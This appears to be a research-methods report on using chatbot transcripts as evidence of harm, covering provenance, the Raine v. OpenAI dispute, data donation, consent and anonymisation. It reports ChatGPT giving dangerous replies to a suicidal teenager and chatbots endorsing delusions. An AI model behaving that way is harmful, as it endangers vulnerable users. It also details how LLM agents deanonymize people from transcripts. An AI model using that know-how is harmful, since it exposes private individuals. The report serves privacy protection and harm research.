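The most convenient proof that a transcript is genuine would be a digital signature. The company would calculate it from the text, the time and the model name using a secret key, and anyone could check it with a matching public key. Any later edit would make the check fail. OpenAI lists no such signature among the contents of a ChatGPT export. Google watermarks text from Gemini with a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which its own detector can recognise. The watermark can suggest that Gemini wrote a passage, but it doesn't identify the account, the date or the conversation.

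Signatures would have a drawback for users. If someone stole M.'s export and published it today, M. could deny having written some of the messages, but a signature would make that denial implausible.

A match between the transcript and the company's logs is the proof that courts can obtain. It is strongest when the user's side has kept its own export, because each side can then catch the other's omissions. If M. had deleted everything, the family would have to trust the company's copy, and the company is not neutral if M. is suing it.

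The third possibility is a cryptographic proof of a web session. When M. opens an old conversation, the browser and OpenAI's server encrypt their traffic with shared keys. The browser can verify that it has reached the real server, but a recording of the session would not convince anyone else, because M. could use the keys to fabricate the server's side. In a session proof, a third party holds part of the key during the session, so M. can't fabricate the server's reply and the third party can't read it. M. can later reveal some passages and keep the rest hidden.

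An open-source project called TLSNotary provides software for this. M. could in principle use it to prove that a reply came from OpenAI's server, without OpenAI's help and while concealing other people's names. But it remains a specialist tool, and proving thousands of messages would be slow. The recipient also has to trust that the third party did not conspire with M.

All three methods establish where the text came from, but not whether M. had told the chatbot to play a role or repeat a sentence word for word. An investigator needs the preceding messages, custom instructions and memories to find that out.

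### Why running the prompts again does not settle it

A chatbot's replies to the same messages vary with chance, the account and the model version, so M.'s transcript could be genuine even if an investigator types those messages into the same chatbot and gets different replies. If a chatbot endorses a certain delusion in one of every 200 replies to a message, an investigator who sends that message 100 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it do so.

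Similar replies don't show that the transcript is real, either, because a forger could also have run the prompts and put M.'s name and dates on the results.

### Completeness and the Raine case

A public dispute about selective quotation arose after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had been talking with ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August.

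In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam's parents quoted many of the messages. In one, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, but that it had seen everything. His parents acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but called these perfunctory. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content.

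In November, OpenAI argued in court that a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death, according to Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*. The company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had used "selective portions" of the chats.

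OpenAI then quoted excerpts it had selected from the transcripts. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* could not check the excerpts against them. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had no explanation for ChatGPT's behaviour in the last hours of Adam's life. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI wrote that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

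An outsider can still draw some conclusions. The quoted exchanges very probably took place, because OpenAI publicly objected to the selection of messages, not to their authenticity. The two accounts are also compatible, since a chatbot can recommend help more than 100 times and still send dangerous replies at other moments. The parents' excerpts are enough to show that ChatGPT did not always respond safely to Adam, and OpenAI's count, if accurate, shows that it did point him towards help.

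Readers cannot work out from the published numbers how often ChatGPT responded well. Dividing the 100 referrals by Adam's 213 mentions of suicide gives 47%, dividing by the 377 flagged messages gives 27%, and dividing by ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions gives 8%. None of these is the share of his suicidal messages that received a referral, because one message can contain several mentions and OpenAI did not publish where in the conversations the referrals appeared. Some of the 1,275 mentions may be referrals themselves, since the name of a suicide helpline often contains the word "suicide".

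The number of referrals depends on what counts as one. An analysis of the account that the family's lawyers shared with reporters led to a published count of 74 suicide warnings, well below OpenAI's figure. Both counts could be right, because OpenAI included suggestions to contact trusted people. Advice to talk to a parent would count towards its total even if it did not count as a suicide warning.

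The timing of the referrals matters more than their total number. A hundred spread over the whole period would suggest something different from a hundred in the first months and none on the last night. Telling these patterns apart would require the full history, with dates. Even then, the transcript alone could not establish what caused Adam's death, despite what OpenAI's lawyers say about a full reading.

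The courts have been slow to test the rival accounts. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others in February, including those of Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, and paused them all until a new judge took over. That judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Courts can also make such records public. A California judge ordered the release of a mass shooter's chats in December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

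People who quote a transcript can make their selection easier to judge without publishing the whole conversation. They can give the total number of messages, explain how they chose the excerpts, and include what came just before and after each one. A chart of messages and referrals per day would show the timing without revealing the text. The best option is to let an independent reader see the whole history and report whether the excerpts are representative.

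### A minimum record of provenance

Anyone who receives M.'s transcript should also receive a record of where it came from. The entries below are invented. A published version would need to include less detail to protect M.'s identity.

| What to record | Entry for M. |
|---|---|
| Source and permission | M. exported the file and agreed to preservation only |
| Product and account | ChatGPT, personal account, mostly the phone app |
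| Export | Requested 3 March, downloaded 5 March, two numbered conversation files, both present |
| Coverage | 4,000 messages in 61 conversations over six weeks, times in UTC |
| Known gaps | M. remembers deleting two chats and using temporary chats on several nights |
| Model and settings | Two model names in the file; memory on; memories and custom instructions photographed 5 March |
| Hash | SHA-256, calculated 5 March and emailed to a lawyer the same day |
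| Copies and changes | Original with M.; sister has a working copy; no edits |
| Checks | Investigator compared 60 random messages and all 12 quoted messages with the live account on 20 March; all matched; no comparison with company logs |
| Excerpts | Sister chose the 12 messages as the most alarming; their positions in the full file are listed |

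## Collecting transcripts from users with their consent

M. has agreed to preserve the conversations but not to show them to anyone. A researcher who wants to read them has to ask M. for a data donation. Researchers can collect chat histories this way from thousands of people without going to court or asking the company for its logs. But donors choose to take part, which creates selection bias.

### From the user's account to the researcher

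In the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company normally has a month to respond. The UK has kept this right, and California and Brazil have similar ones. The right belongs to the user, who can share the copy with a researcher.

Export tools often work even where the law gives users no right to a copy of their data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues asked 300 people to obtain and donate their ChatGPT histories under Article 15 of the GDPR, although 149 of them lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply to residents. Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, have been harder to study. When Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed users of these apps for *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), they found that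 only Replika and Character.AI supported exports. Donors also needed Chrome or Firefox on a computer, so people with only a phone couldn't donate.

The next step is to remove what the donor doesn't want to share and the researchers don't need. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 36 students uploaded their full ChatGPT histories to a secure server, where the team anonymised them before analysis. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used a script that removed names, email addresses and the account profile in the donor's browser before the upload. Filtering before upload is safer because the server never receives the details the script removes. But the script can't catch everything, since people also describe their workplaces, life events and relatives.

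Donors can do some of the editing themselves. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a browser extension that let Character.AI users review their chats and redact passages before uploading them. M. might use such a tool to delete the messages in which the delusion began, so the software should mark every gap to show researchers how much is missing and where.

Some questions can be answered without the text of the conversations. For *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental impact of chatbots, participants ran a program that counted their queries, and they reported only the totals. The researchers didn't see the text, but it may have left the participants' own machines, because the program ran in Google Colab, which normally uses Google's computers. A similar program on M.'s computer could count the messages M. sent between midnight and 5 a.m. each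 night. The counts would help to date the loss of sleep without revealing what M. wrote or what the chatbot replied.

Donors have to consent before they upload anything, and the consent form shouldn't promise more privacy than researchers can deliver. The form for *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of how people interact with chatbots, made two promises that nobody can be sure of keeping for a long personal history. It told participants that "Your anonymity is assured" and that the researchers would receive no personal information.

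The form must also name the companies that will process the text. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sent donated conversations to AI companies for classification, under terms that barred training on them. Karnam and colleagues used a model from OpenAI, which already held the conversations. The safest choice for a transcript like M.'s is to run openly available models on the researchers' own systems, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, so that no outside AI company receives the text.

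Donors can withdraw their transcripts only if researchers can find the files. Destroying every link between a donor and a file protects the donor's identity but prevents researchers from deleting the file on request. Researchers can instead give each donor a random code and store the list of codes and contact details separately from the transcripts. Nobody can withdraw a published finding, so donors also need to know the date after which deleting their file won't change the results.

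Other researchers may want to use a donation later. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used the histories from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study to assess health-privacy risks, treating donors' stated age, gender and country as the correct answers. Some donors might not welcome this reuse, so M. should be able to agree to one study and refuse later ones.

### What donated histories contain

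Karnam and colleagues recruited their 300 donors through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They called the collection InVivoGPT and compared it with WildChat, a public collection from a chatbot service whose users knew others would see their conversations. Nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. For a fairer comparison, the researchers randomly selected 300 of the 837 WildChat users who met InVivoGPT's entry requirements.

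| | InVivoGPT | WildChat's heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations | 138,231 | 125,495 |
| Average turns per conversation (one message and its reply) | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Average duration of a conversation | 16.6 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Average period of activity | 714 days | 333 days |

The 16.6-hour average presumably includes breaks, since people return to old conversations. The standard deviation is almost 199 hours, so a few conversations that lasted weeks probably account for much of the average. M.'s 4,000 messages in 61 conversations come to about 33 turns each, more than five times the InVivoGPT average. Donated histories would therefore be more useful than WildChat for studying harm that develops over a long exchange.

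Researchers can still lose the longest conversations during analysis. Karnam and colleagues obtained no valid labels for 246 conversations, partly because some were too long for the labelling model. These were only 0.2% of the collection, but they may include some of the conversations most like M.'s.

Other panels are larger. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Earlier donation studies had drawn on users in Europe and the United States. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used the chat histories of 2,626 US users, containing more than 1.1 million prompts, which a data company, Measure Protocol, had bought from volunteers. The researchers received the histories already de-identified, which is convenient but prevents them from checking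 a transcript against hospital records.

### Who is missing from each recruitment route

| Route | People likely to be missing | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|
| Paid panel | People in hospital, the dead, children, people who don't do online tasks | Estimating how often something happens among users |
| Open call to people who feel harmed | Unharmed users, people who don't think the chatbot harmed them | Finding rare and severe cases |
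| Support group as intermediary | People who never seek help, people who still value their chatbot | Reaching people who wouldn't trust a stranger with their chats |

Panels recruit people who use a chatbot, whether or not it harmed them, so they can help estimate how common a harm is. But a panel may be too small to include a rare harm. If chatbots contributed to psychosis in one of every 10,000 users (an invented figure), a random sample of 300 users would have about a 3% chance of including even one such person, and a sample of 2,626 about a 23% chance.

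Entry rules can exclude relevant people too. InVivoGPT required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. M., who had 61 conversations in six weeks, would have met neither requirement. Zhang and colleagues required participants to have talked to at least three Character.AI characters, which excluded anyone who talked to only one. Hwang and colleagues accepted only current users, so someone who had quit after a bad experience couldn't join.

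An open call can find severe cases faster. SPIRALS, the Stanford project behind the study of 19 users' chat logs, asks visitors to its website whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot. Visitors can describe the experience with or without sharing transcripts. But someone who is still deluded may not respond. M., for example, would probably have said in the fourth week that the chatbot was helping.

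A support group such as the Human Line Project can help nervous donors through the process and pass on questions from researchers who don't know the donors' names. The group should not choose the transcripts, because its staff might pick the most alarming ones. Donors can upload their transcripts directly to the researchers. To avoid counting anyone twice, the researchers should also ask donors whether they have told their story elsewhere.

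Researchers could combine these routes by asking everyone the same questions and comparing people who answered an open call with panel members of similar age and chatbot use. The comparison could show whether chatbots behaved differently in conversations with people who were harmed, but it wouldn't prove what caused the harm.

### How dropout can change a result

Many people who join a study don't donate their chats. Hwang and colleagues paid participants $5 for a survey and offered another $15 for their Replika or Character.AI chat histories. People who preferred to keep their chats private could instead submit a screenshot of their companion's avatar to prove that they used the app. Nguyen and colleagues later analysed the donations and described how the number of donors with usable data fell.

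| Stage | People left | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 303 | 100% |
| Agreed to donate | 167 | 55% |
| Gave transcripts, not just screenshots | 130 | 43% |
| Had a transcript that was not purely role-play | 110 | 36% |

The 130 donors supplied 155 transcripts, and the researchers removed 41 that consisted only of fiction. In 12 of the remaining 114 (10.5%), they found what they call relational harm, meaning bad experiences or consequences that arise through the relationship with the chatbot.

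Suppose for simplicity that these 12 transcripts came from 12 different people, or 11% of the 110. If harmed people were half as likely as others to reach the final sample, the true share among the 303 would be about 20%. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 6%. So with a moderate difference in who donates, the true share could be almost double the observed 11% or about half of it, and the transcripts alone can't show which is right.

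Of the 1,131 people who completed Zhang and colleagues' survey, 237 (21%) donated chats for an extra $20. Donors confided more in chatbots and had lower well-being than non-donors, which suggests that panel donations may overstate mild distress. They may still understate severe illness, because people too ill to complete a survey can't donate.

According to the paper's text, donors used chatbots more intensively than others, but in its table intensive use is associated with a lower chance of donating. The researchers adjusted for differences between donors and others using a model based on age, gender, relationship status and length of use. The model left out how much people confided in chatbots, so some bias may remain.

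Selection can also occur within one person's history. Zhang and colleagues let donors choose which conversations to share, and Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Chatbots Accommodate* that donors to Hwang's study may have been selective too. They also found that a few people can dominate a collection. The 47 Replika transcripts they kept averaged 564 turns, but half had 30 or fewer. Researchers reporting results from such a collection should count people as well as messages.

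Hwang and colleagues reported that 139 people shared records covering more than a month. Nguyen and colleagues found usable dates for only 63 of the 130 donors, and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours. These accounts are hard to reconcile. The shorter histories would reveal little about harm that builds over weeks.

More participants drop out when researchers follow up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 (37.1%) completed the second survey. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Nobody knows how many of the other 743 had stopped using chatbots, or why.

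### What users think of sharing their chats

The survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* gives some idea of what might reassure people. Its 300 participants, all US ChatGPT users, each read 30 invented scenarios in which someone had shared their conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the purpose, the safeguards and other details. Participants rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was.

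Appropriateness scores did not detectably differ by who received the conversations (a hospital, an insurance company or a university researcher) or by purpose (advertising or research on AI risks). Safeguards had small effects. Sharing conversations without telling the user scored 4.2 points lower, out of 100, than asking for consent first. Leaving in personally identifying information lowered the score by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by 1.4.

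Even with consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information, the estimated score was about 41, below the midpoint. Researchers therefore can't assume that a university's name or a worthy purpose will persuade people to donate. Telling people about the sharing scored about as well as asking them first, but consent is still needed because an average can hide individuals who would strongly object. The participants were also judging imagined sharing by someone else, and might feel differently about a donation they controlled.

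### Donors in crisis, children and the dead

M. has to be well enough to consent, and the sister can consent for M. only if the law allows it. Eagerness to share the transcripts doesn't establish that M. is well enough, because someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a great truth may want everyone to read it.

Once M. is recovering, a live conversation would be a better way to get consent than a web form. Interviewers for *Leveraging ChatGPT and Other NLP Methods for Identifying Risk and Protective Behaviors* (2026) met participants on Zoom before collecting their dating-app and social media data. The interviewers showed participants the consent document, explained it aloud, recorded their agreement and emailed them a copy. An interviewer could also ask M. to explain the study in M.'s own words, then wait two weeks and ask again before anyone opens the file. Rereading the chats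 might upset M. or revive the delusions, so M. shouldn't have to check 4,000 messages alone.

The rules on collecting children's transcripts vary between countries, but researchers generally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. Giving permission shouldn't entitle the parent to read the transcript, because the child may have told the chatbot about abuse at home or about being gay. The donors in the panel studies above were adults, so their chats can't show how chatbots respond to children, who feature in many of the news stories about deaths.

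The GDPR doesn't protect the data of dead people, though EU countries can make their own rules. US federal research rules define a human subject as a living person. A study of dead users' chats may therefore need little formal approval, but using the chats can still hurt people. A researcher should find out who legally controls the user's estate, whether close relatives agree, and whether the user left any wishes about private messages. Asking an ethics board for a review is sensible even when the law doesn't require one. Relatives may not want to read what the user wrote about them, so someone else should be able to prepare the file.

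### People named in the chats and signs of danger

In InVivoGPT, information about family and friends was one of the most common kinds of personal data, almost as common as locations. Asking all these people for consent is rarely practical, and it could reveal to them what the donor had written. Researchers can instead collect only the conversations they need, remove names before upload, and promise not to contact or look up anyone mentioned. If M.'s sister helps with the export, M. should be able to review privately what it contains about the sister.

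Before the first upload, researchers also need a plan for transcripts that suggest someone is in danger. They can't read everything as it arrives. At 20 seconds a turn, one person would need almost 4,600 hours to read InVivoGPT. Software could flag worrying conversations for a trained person to check within, say, two working days. That person would need to read the context, because a threat may be part of a story and the exported conversation may be months old.

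If the danger seems real and current, a clinician on the team normally contacts the donor first, and emergency services if a life is at immediate risk. Some laws also require researchers to report child abuse. These steps depend on being able to reach the donor, which is another reason to keep contact details in a separate, locked list.

### A model consent form

The form below is invented for M.'s case. Each optional use has its own yes-or-no box, so M. can refuse one without leaving the study.

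| Subject | What the form tells M. |
|---|---|
| Purpose and funding | University researchers want to learn how chatbots respond to people with delusions; no AI company is paying for the study |
| What M. gives | Dated ChatGPT conversations from the six weeks before the hospital admission, without the account profile or uploaded files |
| Editing | M. can remove anything before upload, and the software will mark the gap |
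| Risks | Someone might recognise M. even without a name, and rereading the chats could be upsetting |
| Who reads the text | Three named researchers, and a language model on the university's own computers |
| Other people | Software removes the names it recognises; researchers will not contact or look up anyone M. mentions, except in an emergency |
| Optional uses | Comparison with hospital records; paraphrased examples in publications; use in later studies; future contact |
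| Danger | This is not an emergency service, and nobody reads chats as they arrive; the form lists when staff may contact M. or someone else |
| Courts | A court might order the researchers to hand over the transcript; they will tell M. if the law allows it |
| Payment | $30, even if M. removes passages or withdraws |
| Withdrawal | M. can quote a code to have the file deleted; after 1 September, results already calculated will stay |
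| Storage | Encrypted, with contact details kept separately; the researchers delete everything within three years of the study's end |
| Questions | A named researcher, and an ethics office that is independent of the study |

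## Removing identities and controlling who reads the transcripts

If M. signs the consent form, three named researchers can read the transcript. Before they show any of it to anyone else, they have to consider whether a reader could identify M. even with the name deleted.

### How ordinary details single a person out

A direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or passport number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as a job, a town or a date of birth, fits many people, but several together may fit only one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States.

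The usual measure of this risk is k-anonymity. A set of records is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it matches at least k people. If k is 50, someone who knows all of M.'s indirect identifiers still can't tell which of 50 people is M.

In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) estimate k for a chat message by starting with a population and multiplying it by the share of people with each trait. The table applies this method to M., using invented figures.

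| Detail in the transcript | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a certain city | | 600,000 |
| Is 34 years old | 1 in 60 | 10,000 |
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| Entered hospital with delusions in January | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |

The last figure means there is only about a 2% chance that anyone else in the city fits the description, so k is almost certainly 1. Multiplying the shares treats the details as unrelated, which they often aren't. Li and colleagues say that this tends to make k too low, which errs on the side of caution. A more serious weakness is that a language model supplies the shares from memory, without checking them against real statistics.

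Vaguer details fit more people. Suppose the researchers describe M. as a health worker in their thirties, from a region of 6 million people, who entered hospital with delusions that year. If 1 in 6 people are in their thirties, 1 in 10 of those are health workers, and 12 in 10,000 of those health workers have such an admission in a year, the description fits about 120 people. But readers no longer learn that M. was a nurse and might have been awake at 3 a.m. because of night shifts.

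Readers can narrow the group further once they know why M is being studied. If 1 in 100 of those 120 people had spent weeks talking to a chatbot, about one person would remain, and that detail can't be removed because the harm claim is about it.

An indirect identifier can identify a person only to someone who can connect it to them. Hospital records are private, but M.'s colleagues know when M. stopped coming to work, and M.'s sister has posted part of the story online, including screenshots. Anyone who finds a sentence from those screenshots in a published transcript can tell that the transcript is M.'s, even if k seemed large.

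### What remains after software removes the names

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* examined donated chat histories and found that only 2% of the messages with personal information fell into the category of personal identifiers. About 25% concerned work or education, and 12% mood, personality or mental state. The researchers removed messages in which people openly stated their age, gender or similar traits, then had a language model guess those traits from the rest. It guessed correctly for 89% of the men and 95% of the people in India, but for only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Technical questions were among the cues that led it to guess that a writer was male. Such guesses could help someone narrow the search for a donor, but they could also point to the wrong person.

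Writing style can also help identify a user. For *PromptPrint* (2026), Patel, Narayan and Patel took 20 short messages from each of 1,034 users of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Given 16 messages from each of about 830 candidates at a time, their software attributed new messages to the right person 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Replacing some adjectives and adverbs with synonyms made almost no difference, and completely rewriting each message only reduced the figure to 42.9%. Recurring topics probably also helped. To use this method on M., someone would need other text by M., such as posts under M.'s real name.

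Automatic cleaning can miss sensitive data in public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat's creators used software to remove names and email addresses, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that other researchers still found sensitive data, and the creators then removed more. WildChat also gives each user's country and state and a scrambled version of their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used these fields to link conversations that may have come from the same user. Each linked conversation can add a row to a table like M.'s. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that another collection, ShareGPT, is no longer available because it contained social security numbers and other personal information.

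*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports on 179,057 donated conversations in which software had already replaced names, places and phone numbers. A language model still found personal health information in 21.31% of them and rated 3.62% as a high or extreme privacy risk. The software targeted identifiers, so the remaining health information is expected, but this is the information that would hurt someone whose identity was revealed.

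The same researchers found that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. The photographs of M.'s saved memories, taken to document the transcript's provenance, may therefore be a compact profile of M. and need at least as much protection as the messages.

### Experiments in identifying people from transcripts

Language models that can search the web have made it quick and cheap to identify a person from scattered clues, a task that until recently took an investigator hours.

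In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work. A model with web search matched six of these interviews to specific publications, some of which were dissertations with a single author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

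Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interview script for another group in the collection promised participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed to you". People who heard that promise could reasonably have expected anonymity.

Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection, though they had to judge the matches themselves because there was no list of correct names. They also tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the model identified 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each. These people had not been trying to hide, so most anonymous users would be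 harder to identify.

For *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. To test against known answers, they then had a language model write 822 invented interviews using public facts about real people. The five best of 15 setups identified the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Even without web search, three openly available models identified the right person 15% to 28% of the time from what they learned in training.

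The people behind the invented interviews had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so 48% is probably far too high for an ordinary hospital patient. The 3.4% may be too low because it includes only matches the researchers could verify.

Wen and Li also tested ways of protecting the text. They used 143 of the invented interviews, each matched to the right person by at least one setup.

| Treatment of the text | Average success of 12 setups | Success of the best setup |
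|---|---|---|
| No further treatment | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Software masks names, places and similar details | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Software masks them and a model paraphrases the rest | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks finds and removes revealing passages | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| A model replaces true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Removing the revealing passages worked much better than masking names, although it changed less than 3% of the characters. False details worked about as well, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details would also make a transcript unusable as evidence.

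Failed attempts to identify someone can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Someone trying to identify M. could therefore publicly claim that a stranger had been in hospital with delusions.

### Shared conversations that became public

In 2025, many people discovered that anyone could read chatbot conversations they had thought were private. The first large episode involved Meta AI, an app with a public "Discover" feed. SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) reported that some posts included home addresses and information about court cases. Some users seemed to think the Share button saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). Meta said users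 knew they were posting publicly. Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a campaign page, disputed this, saying the app gave no clear sign that a chat was about to become public.

ChatGPT users had to tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", and a line below it explained that the chat could appear in web searches. Willison (2025) argues in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* that the confusion was understandable because "discoverable" is jargon, many people click through any box in their way, and so few would want a private chat on Google that users might assume the box meant something else. Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI removed the option within days of the press coverage and called it a "short-lived experiment".

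OpenAI had nearly 50,000 ChatGPT conversations removed from Google's index, but other people already had copies. Early reports counted about 4,500 conversations in Google's results. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a far larger set that one researcher had downloaded. After the removal, Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages.

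Later that August, search engines turned out to have indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Nolan reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (2025) that Grok's share button came with no warning that chats could become public. Two users whom Forbes contacted did not know that their chats were public. In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude chats. Anthropic responded that people who share a conversation are making it public, according to Nolan's *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (2026). The phrase soon stopped working, but many of the links still opened.

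Somebody who sends a friend a link to one of these conversations hasn't agreed to take part in a study that uses it as evidence of harm. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 82% of the ChatGPT users surveyed considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The archived copies also show why M.'s researchers have to choose their protections before they release anything.

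### What each protection costs in evidence

The options below run roughly from weakest and cheapest to strongest and most expensive. Researchers usually need several, because some limit what the public sees and others limit who handles the original transcripts.

| Protection | Main cost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased quotations | A few hours of careful rewriting | The exact words |
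| Redaction | Days of reading for 4,000 messages | Details that tie the chat to real events |
| Releasing only codes or counts | Coding the whole transcript | Any way for outsiders to check the coding |
| Synthetic transcripts | Writing them and checking for copied details | Proof that any exchange took place |
| Analysis on local models | Powerful computers and staff to run them | Behaviour that the available models miss |
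| Secure room | Staff, software and an approval process | Checks by anyone without access |
| Sending the analysis to the data | A data holder willing to run other people's programs | Surprises that only a reader would notice |

**Paraphrasing quotations** prevents readers from finding the originals with a search engine. Nguyen and colleagues lightly paraphrased every excerpt in their study of companion chatbots. A paraphrase can make a reply sound more or less harmful than it was, so a second person should compare each one with the original. The chatbot's exact words matter most to a harm claim. Researchers can often quote them and paraphrase only M.'s side, provided the chatbot wasn't repeating M.'s details and the sister hasn't posted the same reply.

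**Redaction** can remove the detail that proves harm. Suppose M. wrote that a ward manager was sending secret signals through the staff rota, and the chatbot agreed. If an editor blacks out the manager, the ward and the rota, readers see a chatbot agreeing with something, but can't tell that it was a delusion. The editor could instead write "a superior at work was sending secret signals through a schedule", which hides the workplace but keeps the evidence. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) similarly has a model identify the main topic of an interview and list which details to preserve and which to make more general.

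Replacing dates with day numbers from 1 to 42, while keeping the time of day of each message, would hide when M. was ill but still show the loss of sleep. Readers could then check whether the chatbot's behaviour changed after a software update only if the researchers also gave the model version for each day.

Software can make the first pass at removing identities, but a person has to read the result. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) presents a tool for finding personal information and warns that it can miss identifiers and shouldn't be the only safeguard.

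A report can replace the transcript text with **codes**, which are labels such as "chatbot endorsed a delusion", or with **counts**. Small counts can still identify someone. If a table reports one nurse from a named hospital, the nurse's colleagues will know who it is. Companies can also add random noise to counts (differential privacy) or have a model summarise many chats together, as Anthropic's Clio does.

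*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) partly addresses the problem of checking. To use its released data, other researchers must fetch the conversations from the official WildChat collection, whose creators remove chats when users ask. M.'s researchers could similarly publish codes with message numbers and let approved people look up the text in a protected archive.

**Synthetic transcripts** are invented conversations that imitate real ones. When 30 people tried to tell Wen and Li's invented interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. But models could still name many of the people whose details went into the invented interviews, so invented text isn't automatically anonymous. Wen and Li decided not to release the interviews. A synthetic version of M.'s conversation could be used to train coders or test software, but it should be clearly labeled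 as synthetic because it can't show that a chatbot harmed anyone.

**Analysis on local models** keeps the text away from outside AI companies, but does not protect M. from careless publication. Local models may also miss things. The open models that Nguyen and colleagues ran themselves detected 12 of 14 kinds of overreliant behaviour satisfactorily. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, the available computers limited the choice of model, and the one used did not work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa. Ammari and colleagues instead removed identifiers from students' chats and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label them. That may be reasonable for questions about coursework, but would be a poor choice for M.'s transcript.

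**A secure room**, or secure research environment, may be a physical room or a remote computer system. Approved researchers can read the transcripts and run programs there, but they can't copy anything out, and staff check each result before it leaves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* calls for such controls, along with binding agreements that forbid re-identification. Blocking internet access would prevent web searches, but the agreements are still necessary because models can recognise some people from memory. Researchers inside the room can work with exact dates and wording, so this option preserves far more evidence than redaction. Anyone else must either trust these researchers or apply for access to check their work.

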